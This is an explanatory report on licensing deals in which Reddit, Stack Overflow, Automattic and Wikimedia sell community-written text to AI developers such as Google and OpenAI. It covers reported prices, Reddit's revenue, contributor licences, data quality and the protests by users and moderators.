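# Licensing deals between online communities and AI developers, and their effects on data quality

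## How community writing became training data that is bought and sold

In a licensing deal between an online community and an AI developer, the company or foundation that runs the community (the platform) gives the developer access to its members' posts, usually for money. The members, or contributors, mostly write without pay and do not sign the contract. The best-known sellers are Reddit, a collection of more than 100,000 discussion forums, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's technical questions. Google signed with both in early 2024, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed with Reddit that May. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites press reports of both Google agreements and of an earlier deal, from 2023, in which OpenAI licensed news stories from the Associated Press.

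The trade is young and may not be stable. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces the OpenAI–Reddit relationship through 26 documents, and by September 2026 press coverage described Reddit's licensing income as time-limited and uncertain. In July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026), Reddit did not plan to extend the agreement that lets Google train models on its content. Less than two weeks later, The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported a 21% fall in Reddit's shares after an earnings report with no new data deals.

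### What goes into a training corpus

A training corpus is the text, images or other material from which a model learns. A language model learns mostly by guessing the next token in a text, roughly a chunk of a word, then checking the guess against what the author wrote and adjusting slightly after each miss. A modern corpus holds trillions of tokens. Developers start from a broad copy of the web and add more carefully chosen sources such as code, books and encyclopaedias, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, but they usually keep the details of the mix private.

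Community writing makes up a small share of the training datasets whose makeup is public. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a corpus at the AI company Anthropic whose natural-language part was 55% filtered web pages and 32% internet books. The remaining 13% included Wikipedia, Stack Exchange (the network that Stack Overflow belongs to), patents and film scripts. In *ModernELECTRA* (2026), Stack Exchange supplies 2.6% of the tokens in the first stage of training and 0.8% in the last.

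A source's share of the training data is a poor guide to its importance, though. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, researchers trained a separate small model on each source and found that the amount of text in a source correlated poorly with its quality. So they set the proportions by judgement, training the final model on some small sources six times and on only a quarter of one larger source.

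Forum threads, ranked answers and edited articles have qualities that ordinary web pages often lack. They are recent, and a thread about a software bug can appear within hours of the bug. Much of the material is also conversational, with a question, attempted answers and objections. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, described the attraction by saying that the site holds things "you'd only ever say in therapy, or A.A., or never at all" (Gordon, 2023, *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data*).

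Reddit's posts also come with votes from its members. According to Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), the draft prospectus for its sale of shares, every post starts with one upvote and depends on other members' votes for visibility. The document was written to sell shares, so its claims about how much readers trust the site deserve some skepticism, but the voting mechanism is not in doubt. Developers found two uses for these votes.

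The older use of community data is to filter other text. To build WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages from Reddit links that had at least 3 karma, Reddit's count of net upvotes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes this threshold as a quality heuristic, since the upvotes suggested that a few users had found the page worthwhile. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the process yielded about 8 million documents from 45 million links.

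Developers can also use votes to train a model to predict what people prefer. Askell and colleagues assembled pairs of better and worse texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, where an editor's reversal of vandalism provides a good and a bad version of the same article. A model trained to score such pairs can then be used to guide another model towards answers people like. *KARMA* (2026) trains a scoring model on Reddit comments, and the model classifies comments it has not seen with 71% accuracy from their text and context alone. Votes record approval, so a funny but wrong answer can receive many of them.

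### Stock and flow, training and display

*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the stock of data a community has already accumulated from the flow of new data its members add. Reddit reported that its stock included more than 16 billion comments at the end of 2023, and that the flow averaged 7.5 million comments a day that year. At that rate, users add about 2.7 billion comments a year, or about a sixth of the stock built up since 2005.

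The distinction between stock and flow affects bargaining. A developer that copied the stock of existing posts years ago still has it, whatever the platform or its contributors later decide. They can still control the flow of new posts, because the platform can charge for a live feed and contributors can stop writing. A developer also needs new posts to keep its model up to date on recent events.

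A second distinction is between buyers training a model on the text and displaying it to users. In training, the model processes a thread along with billions of others, which slightly adjusts its behaviour, normally with no link back to the person who wrote the thread. For example, a model might learn how people talk about tents from thousands of old camping threads. In display use, a system fetches the thread when somebody asks a question and quotes, summarises or cites it in the answer. For example, a search page might answer "which tent survives high wind?" with a summary of three Reddit comments and a link to them.

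One contract can cover both displaying a community's content and training on it. Google said its arrangement with Reddit would let it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google*. The two uses affect a community differently. Each time someone asks a question, a displayed answer either sends them to the original thread or makes the visit unnecessary. *Good Question!* (2026) cites Taraborelli's 2015 term for this danger, the "paradox of reuse", in which the more useful a community's content is elsewhere, the less reason people have to visit the community that produced it.

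### From free copying to paid access

At first, developers scraped community writing, meaning they copied it from sites automatically and without a contract, or they used copies that others had collected. WebText was assembled this way. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used 1.5 billion Reddit comments from Pushshift, a third-party archive that had been collecting the site's posts since 2015, as training data. Nobody was making much money from the arrangement while chatbots were research projects.

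ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made community writing more commercially important. In April 2023 Reddit announced charges for heavy use of its API, which other companies' programs use to read the site. Google and OpenAI had both said by then that they used Reddit data, and Huffman, as quoted by Gordon, told the New York Times that Reddit did not need to give that value to some of the largest companies in the world "for free". Stack Overflow's *Community is the future of AI* (2023), also from April, described the company's questions and answers as material from which AI systems learn. Six weeks later, in Stack Overflow's *CEO Update* (2023), its chief executive likewise wrote, "We should be compensated for that data".

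Both companies gave the health of their communities as a reason, but they also needed money. The same Stack Overflow update mentions a 10% cut in staff, and Reddit lost $90.8 million in 2023 while preparing to go public.

Developers pay for text they had been taking for free partly because of legal risk and partly for convenience. *Reddit and Stack Overflow ask AI devs to pay for data* noted that the legal status of existing datasets was undetermined and that lawsuits over scraped text were under way. The announcement that 9to5Mac reproduces promises Google structured access to Reddit's existing posts and to new ones as they appear, which is more useful than a scraped copy that goes out of date.

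### Three sides of data quality

Provenance is the record of who made a piece of data, when, under what permission, and how it reached the corpus. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian-Portuguese model, has a fairly good record. Every portion of its cleaned text is stored with its source, a language tag for each document and a quality score, so outsiders can check the mixture later.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes the opposite policy for a Tamil model. The model's builders had earlier reviewed how each dataset came to exist, but they replaced the reviews with a single rule. They would admit any dataset that its publisher had put on the sharing site Hugging Face under an open licence, regardless of how the publisher had obtained or generated the text. An open licence settles permission but leaves most other questions about provenance unanswered. Of roughly 1.35 billion tokens of Tamil in Latin letters,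 people had written about 0.02 billion, and the rest was machine translation and conversations produced by another model.

Diversity is the range of people, languages, subjects and views in a corpus, together with how far new material differs from old. Peukert and colleagues illustrate the two parts with photographs of New York. Pictures of every neighbourhood from many angles add variety, while new pictures of the skyline add novelty because the buildings change. Reddit's thousands of active forums cover a wide range of subjects, but by its own count, over 90% of posts in late 2023 were in English. A corpus can inherit this kind of skew even when it contains no Reddit posts. WebText held only pages that Reddit users had linked to, and *Lessons from Archives* (2019) points out that it therefore took on the site's biases and user demographic.

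Trustworthiness is the extent to which content is what it appears to be, which here means accurate and written by a person in good faith. Posts in old archives are more likely to have been written by people. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses Reddit posts from 2005 to December 2022. Nearly all of them predate ChatGPT, so people must have written the great majority, though older, cruder bots also posted on the site. By contrast, a post that appears to be a happy customer's mattress recommendation is untrustworthy if a marketing firm's chatbot wrote it. In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) warn of manipulation by vested interests and the growing difficulty of telling people from machines online.

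Data with excellent provenance can still have worthless content. For example, a licensed feed may deliver that mattress post with its date, account name and clear permission to use it.

### How a deal could change a corpus, and why the effect is hard to measure

A licensing contract affects future training data in several steps. It gives the platform a reason to set access rules, such as charging for the live feed and blocking copying by anyone who has not paid. Contributors who learn of the rules or the sale may keep posting, post differently, delete old work or leave. Their choices change how much content there is, what it covers and who writes it, and developers then copy that content into a corpus. This sequence can fail, since contributors who never hear of a contract cannot react to it, and a deleted post survives in any copy a developer made beforehand. Access rules can also change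 a corpus without any response from contributors, as when a university loses a source that a large company can afford.

The effects of these deals are hard to measure, mainly because of their timing. The deals began in 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT gave people another place to ask questions, and just as AI search was spreading. Google launched AI Overviews, generated summaries that answer search queries, for all US users on 14 May 2024, the same month OpenAI and Reddit made their agreement. If posting on a forum fell between 2022 and 2025, comparing those two years cannot separate the effect of a deal from the effects of chatbots and AI search.

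A longer data series is of limited help in measuring a deal's effect. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) fits a trend to Stack Overflow activity before ChatGPT, extends it past November 2022, and treats the gap between that trend and actual activity as the effect of ChatGPT's release. This method is reasonable when a sudden event follows a stable period, but a deal signed in 2024 does not follow one, because ChatGPT had already changed the trend.

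Researchers therefore prefer difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Take two forums with invented numbers of posts per week, where only Forum A signs a deal:

| | Before the deal | After the deal | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forum A (deal) | 10,000 | 7,000 | −3,000 |
| Forum B (no deal) | 10,000 | 8,000 | −2,000 |
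| Difference between the changes | | | −1,000 |

Forum A lost 3,000 posts after its deal. Forum B lost 2,000 without any deal, so Forum A would probably have lost about as many anyway, because of chatbots or something else. The estimated effect of the deal is therefore (−3,000) − (−2,000) = −1,000 posts, not the −3,000 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

The table's figure of −1,000 measures the deal's effect only if Forum A would have lost 2,000 posts without the deal, as Forum B did. Suppose Forum A is about programming and Forum B is about gardening, and chatbots are better at answering programming questions. Forum A might have lost 3,000 posts anyway, in which case the deal had no effect, but the table would still show −1,000. Differences like this occur in practice. *Good Question!* reviews studies that found that activity on Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT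 appeared, while programming communities on Reddit showed no comparable drop.

Migration causes a different error. If 500 of Forum B's weekly posts come from people who left Forum A in protest, Forum B would have lost 2,500 weekly posts without them, and the deal reduced Forum A's weekly posts by only 500. Those 500 posts moved to Forum B, so the deal accounts for none of the fall in the two forums' combined total.

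It is easier to find a good comparison group for studying AI search than for studying the licensing deals. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) uses data from 105,012 Reddit forums to compare those suitable for work with adult ones, before and after the launch of AI Overviews. The deals may still affect this comparison. Gordon reported that the access rules Reddit announced in 2023 limited outside programs' access to "mature content", so licensing may have reached the two groups unequally.

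The cleanest case for studying the effect of handing contributors' work to AI developers comes from photography. In August 2020, the image site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for commercial uses that included AI training. Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose work was included with those whose work was not. Both groups used the same site in the same months, more than two years before ChatGPT. The Reddit–Google agreement covers public posts and comments generally, so researchers have to look for an unlicensed comparison group on another site.

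## What the deals sell, to whom and at what price

The parties have not published their contracts. The known terms come from company announcements, Reddit's filings with the US stock-market regulator and press reports. These sources cover who signed and when fairly well, but contain much less about price. Reddit gives combined totals for all its buyers, while Stack Overflow and Automattic, the company behind the blogging sites Tumblr and WordPress.com, have given no prices.

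| Platform | Buyer | Date | What the buyer gets | Reported price | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | Old and new posts, for training and display | About $60 million a year (press estimate) | No |
| Reddit | OpenAI | May 2024 | A live feed of posts, for use in ChatGPT and other products | About $70 million a year (press estimate) | No |
| Stack Overflow | Google | February 2024 | Questions and answers, for Google's coding assistant | Undisclosed | No |
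| Stack Overflow | OpenAI | May 2024 | The same material, credited when ChatGPT displays it | Undisclosed | No |
| Automattic | Midjourney and OpenAI, according to press reports | February 2024 (reported) | Public posts, except from users who opt out | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Perplexity and others | From 2022 | Fast, reliable feeds of content that anyone may reuse | Undisclosed for each customer | No |

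Reddit and Stack Overflow each sold the same material to Google and then, within three months, to OpenAI. A platform can do this because it still has the posts after selling a copy. A developer who pays therefore gains an advantage only over rivals who can't or won't pay.

### Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI

When Reddit published its prospectus in February 2024, it had signed data-licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over the next two to three years, 404 Media reported. Reddit did not name the buyers or give the price of any single contract. Reuters reported the same week that Google's contract was worth $60 million a year.

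The $60 million a year and the $203 million total are consistent if Google is by far the largest buyer. A three-year contract would come to $180 million, or 89% of the total, and leave $23 million for other buyers. A two-year contract would come to $120 million and leave $83 million. OpenAI signed in May, so its payments are on top of the $203 million. The estimate of $70 million a year for OpenAI also comes from the press, and neither company has confirmed it.

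Reddit's filings describe both continuous access through its API and quarterly bulk transfers of data. A system that answers questions about last night's match needs posts within minutes, so it needs the API. A team preparing a training run wants a large, complete file that it can clean and filter over several weeks, and a quarterly copy is good enough for that.

The contracts also carry conditions. Reddit's public content policy, issued in May 2024, requires licensees to respect a user's decision to delete a post and bars them from using posts to identify people, target advertising at them or run background checks. A buyer can follow the deletion rule fairly easily in display use, by dropping the post from the index it searches. The rule is harder to follow in training. If a user deletes a post in May and the buyer trained a model on it in March, the buyer can remove the post from its files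 and from the next training run, but that does not undo the post's effect on the existing model. It is not publicly known how far the contracts oblige a buyer to go in that case, or whether Reddit checks.

OpenAI gets Reddit's live feed in exchange for more than a fee. Reddit can also build features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI became an advertiser on the site. Google's agreement also gave Reddit use of Google's AI services. These exchanges make the price harder to determine. For example, OpenAI's spending on advertisements counts as Reddit's advertising income, so the licensing figures exclude it even if the two companies negotiated the advertising and the license together.

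OpenAI also had an unusual connection to Reddit through its chief executive, Sam Altman. Robison (2024), writing in Fortune the day after Reddit filed its prospectus, noted that Altman held 8.7% of Reddit, a stake potentially worth about $435 million, and wondered whether OpenAI might get a deal of its own. OpenAI got one less than three months later. The companies' announcement disclosed Altman's shareholding and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. Those steps address the conflict of interest on OpenAI's side, but they don't help an outsider judge whether a buyer with no such connection would have paid the same $70 million, if that is the price.

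### Stack Overflow and Automattic

Stack Overflow sells access to its questions and answers, including their votes and tags, through a paid feed called OverflowAPI. Google was the first customer it announced, in February 2024. Google planned to bring Stack Overflow answers into Gemini for Google Cloud, its assistant for programmers, and Stack Overflow agreed to use Google's cloud services. The OpenAI agreement that May was similar, with Stack Overflow using OpenAI's models in its own products.

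Both agreements emphasize credit more than Reddit's do. Stack Overflow's contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse an answer, even commercially, if they name its source and share adaptations on the same terms. A buyer can easily name the source of an answer it displays by adding a link, but it has no obvious way to credit ten million answers used in training. The announcements covered credit only for displayed answers.

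Copies of the older questions and answers had circulated freely for years under that licence, so Google and OpenAI were probably paying for convenience and legal safety, as with Reddit. With a contract, a developer does not have to argue in court about whether training meets the licence's conditions.

Automattic's deals are much less certain than Reddit's. In February 2024, press reports based on internal documents described the company as close to selling Tumblr and WordPress.com posts to OpenAI and to Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Automattic responded that it was working with "select AI companies" whose plans respected attribution, opt-outs and control, and it added a setting for users who wanted to keep their blogs out. It did not name the companies or a price. This evidence points to negotiations and a general intention to sell, but it does not confirm a completed deal with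 either company.

### What Reddit earns from licensing

Reddit is the only one of these sellers whose accounts allow a reasonable estimate of licensing income over time. The estimate is imprecise because Reddit reports licensing under "other revenue", which also includes sales to its own users, such as Premium subscriptions. The annual figures below come from Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note to its accounts, and the quarterly figures come from its results for 2026.

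| Period | Other revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | 6.4% |
| January–March 2026 | $39 million | 5.9% |
| April–June 2026 | $43 million | 5.3% |
| July–September 2026 | $48 million | 5.4% |

The jump of almost $100 million in 2024 is the clearest sign of the deals, because nothing else on that revenue line is likely to have grown sevenfold in the year the contracts began. If all $15 million of the 2023 revenue came from sales to users, and those sales stayed about the same, licensing brought in about $125 million in 2025. This estimate is rough because some of the 2023 revenue may have come from licensing, and sales to users may have grown since.

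Advertising then grew faster than licensing, rising from $789 million in 2023 to $2.06 billion in 2025. Other revenue has kept growing, though, and its year-over-year growth accelerated in 2026, from 15% in the first quarter (Reddit, 2026) to 24% in the second and 35% in the third, when advertising brought in $847 million, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

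Reddit also disclosed that, at the end of 2025, it still expected $143.7 million from signed contracts lasting more than a year, mostly content licences. It expected to record $118.9 million of this as revenue in 2026 and the remaining $24.8 million in 2027. If the revenue came in evenly over 2026 and Reddit signed nothing new, about $55 million would have been left at the end of September 2026.

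This schedule is the best available check on the press estimates, and it shows that they are in the right range. The estimates of $60 million a year from Google and $70 million from OpenAI total $130 million, more than the $118.9 million Reddit expected in 2026 from all its long contracts together. At least one estimate is therefore probably a little high, unless part of the fees varies with use and falls outside the schedule, or one contract ends before the end of 2026.

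The $24.8 million on the schedule for 2027 would also fit a three-year OpenAI contract signed in May 2024, with Google's contract ending around the turn of the year. At $70 million a year, OpenAI would pay about $26 million between January and the middle of May 2027. Reddit does not split the figure by buyer, so other combinations could produce it just as well.

The schedule also hints that Reddit has buyers other than Google and OpenAI. Three quarters of the scheduled $118.9 million is about $89 million, but Reddit's other revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $130 million. The $41 million difference is much more than Reddit's other revenue for all of 2023. Some of it must be sales to users, but some probably comes from licences that are new, short or priced by use. When an analyst asked on the July earnings call whether anyone besides Google and OpenAI wanted the data, Huffman replied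 "Of course" and described growing interest "for different use cases or at different scales" (Reddit, 2026). He named no one and was speaking to investors who were worried about this, but the accounts make his claim somewhat more believable.

#### Revenue per daily user

The third quarter's $48 million works out to about $0.37 per daily user, based on Rijo's figure of 130.3 million daily users. By the same calculation, advertising brought in $6.50 per daily user. The licensing figure was about $0.31 in the first quarter and $0.33 in the second.

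Comparing the $0.37 with Reddit's other business shows that an average visitor is worth far more to the company as a viewer of advertisements than as a source of training data. But the figure is not the price of a contributor's writing. Most daily users only read, and many of the people who wrote the archive left the site years ago, so they are not counted even though the buyers have their posts. The $48 million also includes subscriptions that users paid for.

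The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the contracts. Reddit warned in October that its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter because fewer people were arriving from search engines. If they fell by 12% while other revenue stayed the same, the figure would rise to $0.42. Dividing by logged-in users would come closer to counting the people who write, but Reddit stopped publishing that number after the second quarter.

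A rough price can also be calculated per post instead of per person. Huffman told investors in July that the site held 26 billion posts and comments, 1 billion of them added since the first quarter. Other revenue in the second quarter was $43 million, or about four cents for each new post or comment. This overstates the price of new writing, because the buyers also get access to the older 25 billion items and the revenue again includes sales to users.

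### The renewal talks

Reddit signed its first contracts in January 2024 for terms of up to three years, so the longest run out in early 2027. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Reddit was already in early talks with Google about a new agreement. According to the report, Reddit wanted a price that rises as its content becomes more important to AI answers, and it wanted Google to send it more people who might join in and post.

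An example with invented numbers shows the case for charging per answer. Suppose a buyer pays Reddit a flat $60 million a year and draws on it in 10 billion answers, or 0.6 cents an answer. If the buyer's chatbot becomes popular and the count doubles to 20 billion, the price per answer halves and the buyer gets the whole benefit. If the buyer paid per answer, Reddit would share the gain, but it would also take on the risk of earning less if the buyer switched to other sources.

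Usage pricing also has practical problems. The buyer holds the records of what its system fetched, so the seller has to trust those records or pay for an audit. The method works only for display, because a developer can count how often a search feature fetched a thread, but training produces no such count. A contract would therefore need a flat fee as well to pay the seller for training.

The demand for traffic has more to do with the future supply of data than the fee does, because readers who arrive from Google may eventually write new posts. The first contracts seem to have disappointed Reddit on traffic. Huffman said in October 2025 that AI search was "not a traffic driver today", AdExchanger reported, though he still called relations with the AI partners "healthy". By July 2026, EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* described an "ongoing dispute"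 with Google and falling referrals from it.

International Business Times reported in July 2026 that Reddit would let the Google agreement lapse, but other outlets reported only that Reddit was considering it. Eight days later, on Reddit's earnings call, an analyst asked Huffman whether he could imagine not licensing to Google and OpenAI at all in 2027. He answered that "the range of outcomes is wide". When asked for a date by which investors would know, he talked about search traffic and did not give one.

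Huffman said on that call that the deals "aren't binary". He listed four ways buyers use Reddit's content: for training models, for post-training, for grounding (a form of display use), and as a search index. Post-training is the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model converses, or in his words "to teach models how to talk". For Google he added ordinary search links and AI Overviews, and said that Reddit could decide on each separately. So "ending the deal" might mean that Google loses the right to train on new posts but continues to show Reddit in search results. That would make a considerable difference to future training corpora, though Google's users would hardly notice it.

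Part of Google's position is that it has never conceded that it needs a licence. When it announced its 2024 agreement with Reddit, it said the partnership did not change how it uses publicly available pages that its crawler can reach, whether for indexing, training or display. On this view, Google pays Reddit for better access, and the end of the contract would return both companies to the situation before the deal. Google also disputes the general complaint about traffic. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that the total number of clicks from Google to websites had stayed roughly stable over the year. Google has a strong interest in making that claim, and a stable total across the web can hide large losses for particular sites.

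Google has the financial advantage in this dispute because Reddit can more easily afford to lose the licence than its place in Google's search results. The reported licence fee of $60 million a year is just under 2% of Reddit's revenue over the last four quarters, which was about $3.09 billion by Rijo's count. Reddit says that people who log in and use its app account for more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. The remaining visitors, many of whom come from search, could still be worth close to $600 million a year, ten times the licence fee. Reddit's main threat is to withhold new posts, but Google could respond by showing Reddit less in search results, without changing the contract.

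Google would presumably keep the posts it has received since 2024, unless the contract makes it delete them when it ends, but it would have trouble replacing the supply of new ones. OpenAI would receive new posts for a few months longer if its contract does run until May.

Going by these dates, the first agreements were still in force in December 2026 but in their last weeks. The third-quarter results are consistent with that, since other revenue grew faster than in any earlier quarter of the year. The results are a poor guide to what comes next, because a fixed contract pays the same amount until it ends.

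### Wikimedia sells speed and reliability

Since 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has offered large companies a paid service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which superficially resembles these licensing deals. Google became one of its first customers in 2022. In January 2026, the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Perplexity (an AI search company) and Mistral AI (a French developer) among its other customers.

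As Enterprise customers, these companies pay for a faster and steadier supply of Wikipedia's text, not for permission to use it. The text carries the same kind of Creative Commons licence as Stack Overflow's, and anyone can download all of it for free. Enterprise customers can receive each edit as it happens, fetch single articles on demand or download a complete snapshot, all in a consistent format and with a contractual guarantee that the service will stay available. If a vandal changes a politician's entry to say that she has died and another editor reverses it two minutes later, a company that copies Wikipedia once a month might capture the false version and display it for weeks. A company with a live feed would receive the correction almost at once.

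Wikipedia is always available for free, which limits what the Wikimedia Foundation can charge. A customer will pay no more than roughly what it would cost to build and maintain its own system for collecting and cleaning Wikipedia's content. In the 2023–24 financial year, Wikimedia Enterprise brought in about $3.4 million, less than 2% of the foundation's revenue. Reddit's other revenue for 2024 was more than thirty times as large.

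Reddit's text is probably not thirty times as useful for training as Wikipedia's. Wikipedia is better edited, covers far more languages, and is already in nearly every large corpus. Reddit more likely commands a higher price because it can keep out developers who have not paid. If courts or technology made that impossible, its price would fall towards the cost of convenient delivery. Wikimedia's price does not depend on keeping anyone out, so a university or a small company can train on the same articles as Google, though it gets them more slowly.

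## What contributors had agreed to and how they protested

Reddit could sell access to its archive without asking the people who wrote it, because they had all accepted terms that allowed the sale. Stack Overflow and Automattic relied on different kinds of permission, which affects how much an unhappy contributor can withdraw.

### How a platform can sell what it did not write

Reddit users keep the copyright in their posts, but by accepting the user agreement they give Reddit a licence, which The Stack quoted in early 2024 as "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". Non-exclusive means users can still publish the same text elsewhere or sell it to someone else. Sublicensable means Reddit can pass its permission on to a company such as Google. Royalty-free means Reddit owes users nothing when it does so, and irrevocable means they cannot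 cancel the licence later.

The same clause lets Reddit remove the information attached to a post. Users also give up their "moral rights", which in many countries include an author's right to be named. The Stack noted that the clause also covers users in Britain and the European Economic Area. It may be weaker in some of those countries, since French law, for example, does not let authors give up their moral rights.

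European law can also give the platform rights of its own to license. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the law on research with social media data, describes two layers of protection. Copyright can cover a single post, since the EU's top court has held that even an eleven-word extract may qualify if it shows the author's own creative choices. A separate database right can cover the whole collection if the platform invested substantially in gathering, checking or presenting it. On this view, a contributor may own a comment about tents while Reddit owns rights in the archive that contains it.

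Reddit's broad licence to users' posts predates ChatGPT by years. The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content* quoted an early version that was already perpetual and irrevocable, and complained that it allowed commercial use. Someone who described a divorce on Reddit in 2018 had therefore probably given Reddit all the permission it needed, but is much less likely to have expected the post to train a chatbot. The Record remarked that few users could have imagined this for most of the site's history.

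Contributors to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia license their work to everyone, not just to the platform, under a Creative Commons "share-alike" licence that sets conditions on credit and adaptations. The licence is irrevocable, so even if an author stops distributing an answer, anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. Newer versions of the licence do let authors ask a re-user to remove their name.

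If a company breaks the conditions, its permission ends and the author can sue for infringement, which gives these contributors one advantage over Reddit's. But the conditions apply only where copyright law requires permission. If a court decides that training is fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, a developer can train on the answers without crediting anyone.

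Stack Overflow's terms also give the company separate permission to use contributions commercially, even after their authors remove them. It is unclear whether the company can pass on to OpenAI any rights beyond those in the public licence.

Automattic could share the public posts of Tumblr and WordPress.com users unless they changed a setting to opt out, which excluded their posts from later deliveries. The company also promised to tell its partners regularly who had newly opted out, and to ask them to remove those users' posts from past material and future training. It did not say what would happen if a partner refused.

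| | Reddit | Stack Overflow and Wikipedia | Tumblr and WordPress.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets permission? | Reddit, which can pass it on | Everyone, if they give credit and share alike | Automattic, which shares posts unless the blogger opts out |
| Can a contributor take the text off the site? | Yes | Only partly, and others can restore it | Yes |
| Must a buyer stop using a copy it already has? | Yes, under Reddit's policy | No | Automattic says it will ask |
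| Does withdrawal change a finished model? | No | No | No |

Reddit's contributors agree to the broadest licence in the table, but they have the greatest practical power to withdraw a post. That power comes from the deletion rule in Reddit's content policy. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reported that the rule covers comments as well as posts. Stack Overflow's contributors have a licence with better conditions but may be unable to delete a popular answer.

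Deleting a Reddit account leaves its posts in place without the username, so a user who wants the text gone has to delete the posts first. Replies that quote a deleted comment also stay up. Reddit warned investors that it might be unable to control its partners' behaviour, even though its contracts include protections against misuse.

### The Reddit blackout of June 2023

Reddit's largest protest came half a year before its first AI contracts and was mainly about phone apps. When the company announced charges for its API in April 2023, Huffman talked about AI developers. The Stack quotes the company as saying more broadly that it needed to be "a self-sustaining business" and could not subsidise companies that used its data on a large scale. Independent apps for reading Reddit used the same API, and their makers soon learned that they would have to pay too.

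Reddit's price for API access was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Christian Selig, the developer of the popular app Apollo, said its users made about 7 billion requests a month, which would cost about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. He announced he would close the app. Many of Reddit's volunteer moderators were angry because they ran their forums with tools that depended on the API. Blind users relied on some independent apps because Reddit's own app worked badly with screen readers.

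On 12 June, moderators of more than 8,000 forums made their forums private or stopped new posts, and most planned to reopen after 48 hours. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that daily visits to Reddit fell by about 7% during the blackout. Huffman told employees, in a memo that The Verge published, that the company had seen no significant effect on revenue so far.

The 7% estimate measures visits, which are mostly for reading, so it is a poor measure of how much people wrote. Posting must have fallen in the closed forums, but only because nobody could post there, so the drop is not evidence that contributors decided to withhold their work.

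The number of people who supported the protest is also unknown. A dozen moderators can close a forum with 30 million subscribers, some of whom will have opposed the closure and many of whom will not have noticed. Some moderators held polls first, but voters in such polls are usually a forum's most active members.

Reddit kept its prices but exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps and moderation tools. Apollo and several other apps closed at the end of June. Reddit also told moderators who kept their forums closed that they could lose their positions, and it removed some of them. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, an Associated Press story from mid-2024, reported that Reddit had not tried to punish users who protested. That may be fair for ordinary contributors, but it leaves out the moderators Reddit threatened or removed.

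Some protesters ran scripts that overwrote their old comments, and others moved to Lemmy, a network of similar forums run by volunteers. Lemmy gained tens of thousands of active users that summer. Reddit still claimed about 70 million visitors a day in early 2024, according to The Stack, so readers did not leave en masse. But Reddit could still have lost a few thousand people who wrote an unusually large share of the good answers.

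The blackout is therefore weak evidence about how contributors feel about AI training. When Reddit's plan to sell their posts became public in February 2024, many users complained on its forums, as The Record reported, but they organised no protest on the scale of the June 2023 blackout. One likely reason is that the API charges took away apps people used every day, while the AI contracts changed nothing they could see. The failure of the first protest may also have discouraged users from organising another.

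A second blackout would be harder to organise because, since September 2024, moderators have needed Reddit's approval to make a public forum private. Reddit's AI contracts cover public posts, so closing a forum would interrupt the supply to Google and OpenAI as well as to readers. The rule makes the data supply more dependable for buyers and removes contributors' most effective form of collective protest.

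### Stack Overflow in May 2024

The protest at Stack Overflow was much smaller, but its participants were objecting directly to an AI contract, the partnership with OpenAI that the company announced on 6 May 2024. OpenAI's announcement quoted Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, on the value of a community with more than 59 million questions and answers. Relations with that community were already poor, since many moderators had gone on strike the previous summer over AI-written answers.

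Stack Overflow (2024) also announced the deal on Meta, the part of its site where members discuss how the site works. One copy of that post has a score of −1,065 (upvotes minus downvotes). Each member can vote only once, so if the copy is accurate, at least 1,065 people downvoted the post. People who read Meta tend to be especially committed to the site, so they may not be representative of its users, but they include many of the people whose answers OpenAI was paying for.

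Some members went further and set out to delete or alter their own answers. One wrote, in a comment quoted by ITPro, "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one." The software stops authors from deleting an answer once the asker has accepted it, so several protesters edited theirs instead. One replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message and reported that moderators had restored the originals within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. Bilic Arar reported in *Do not delete* that the company also warned suspended users not to delete content after they returned.

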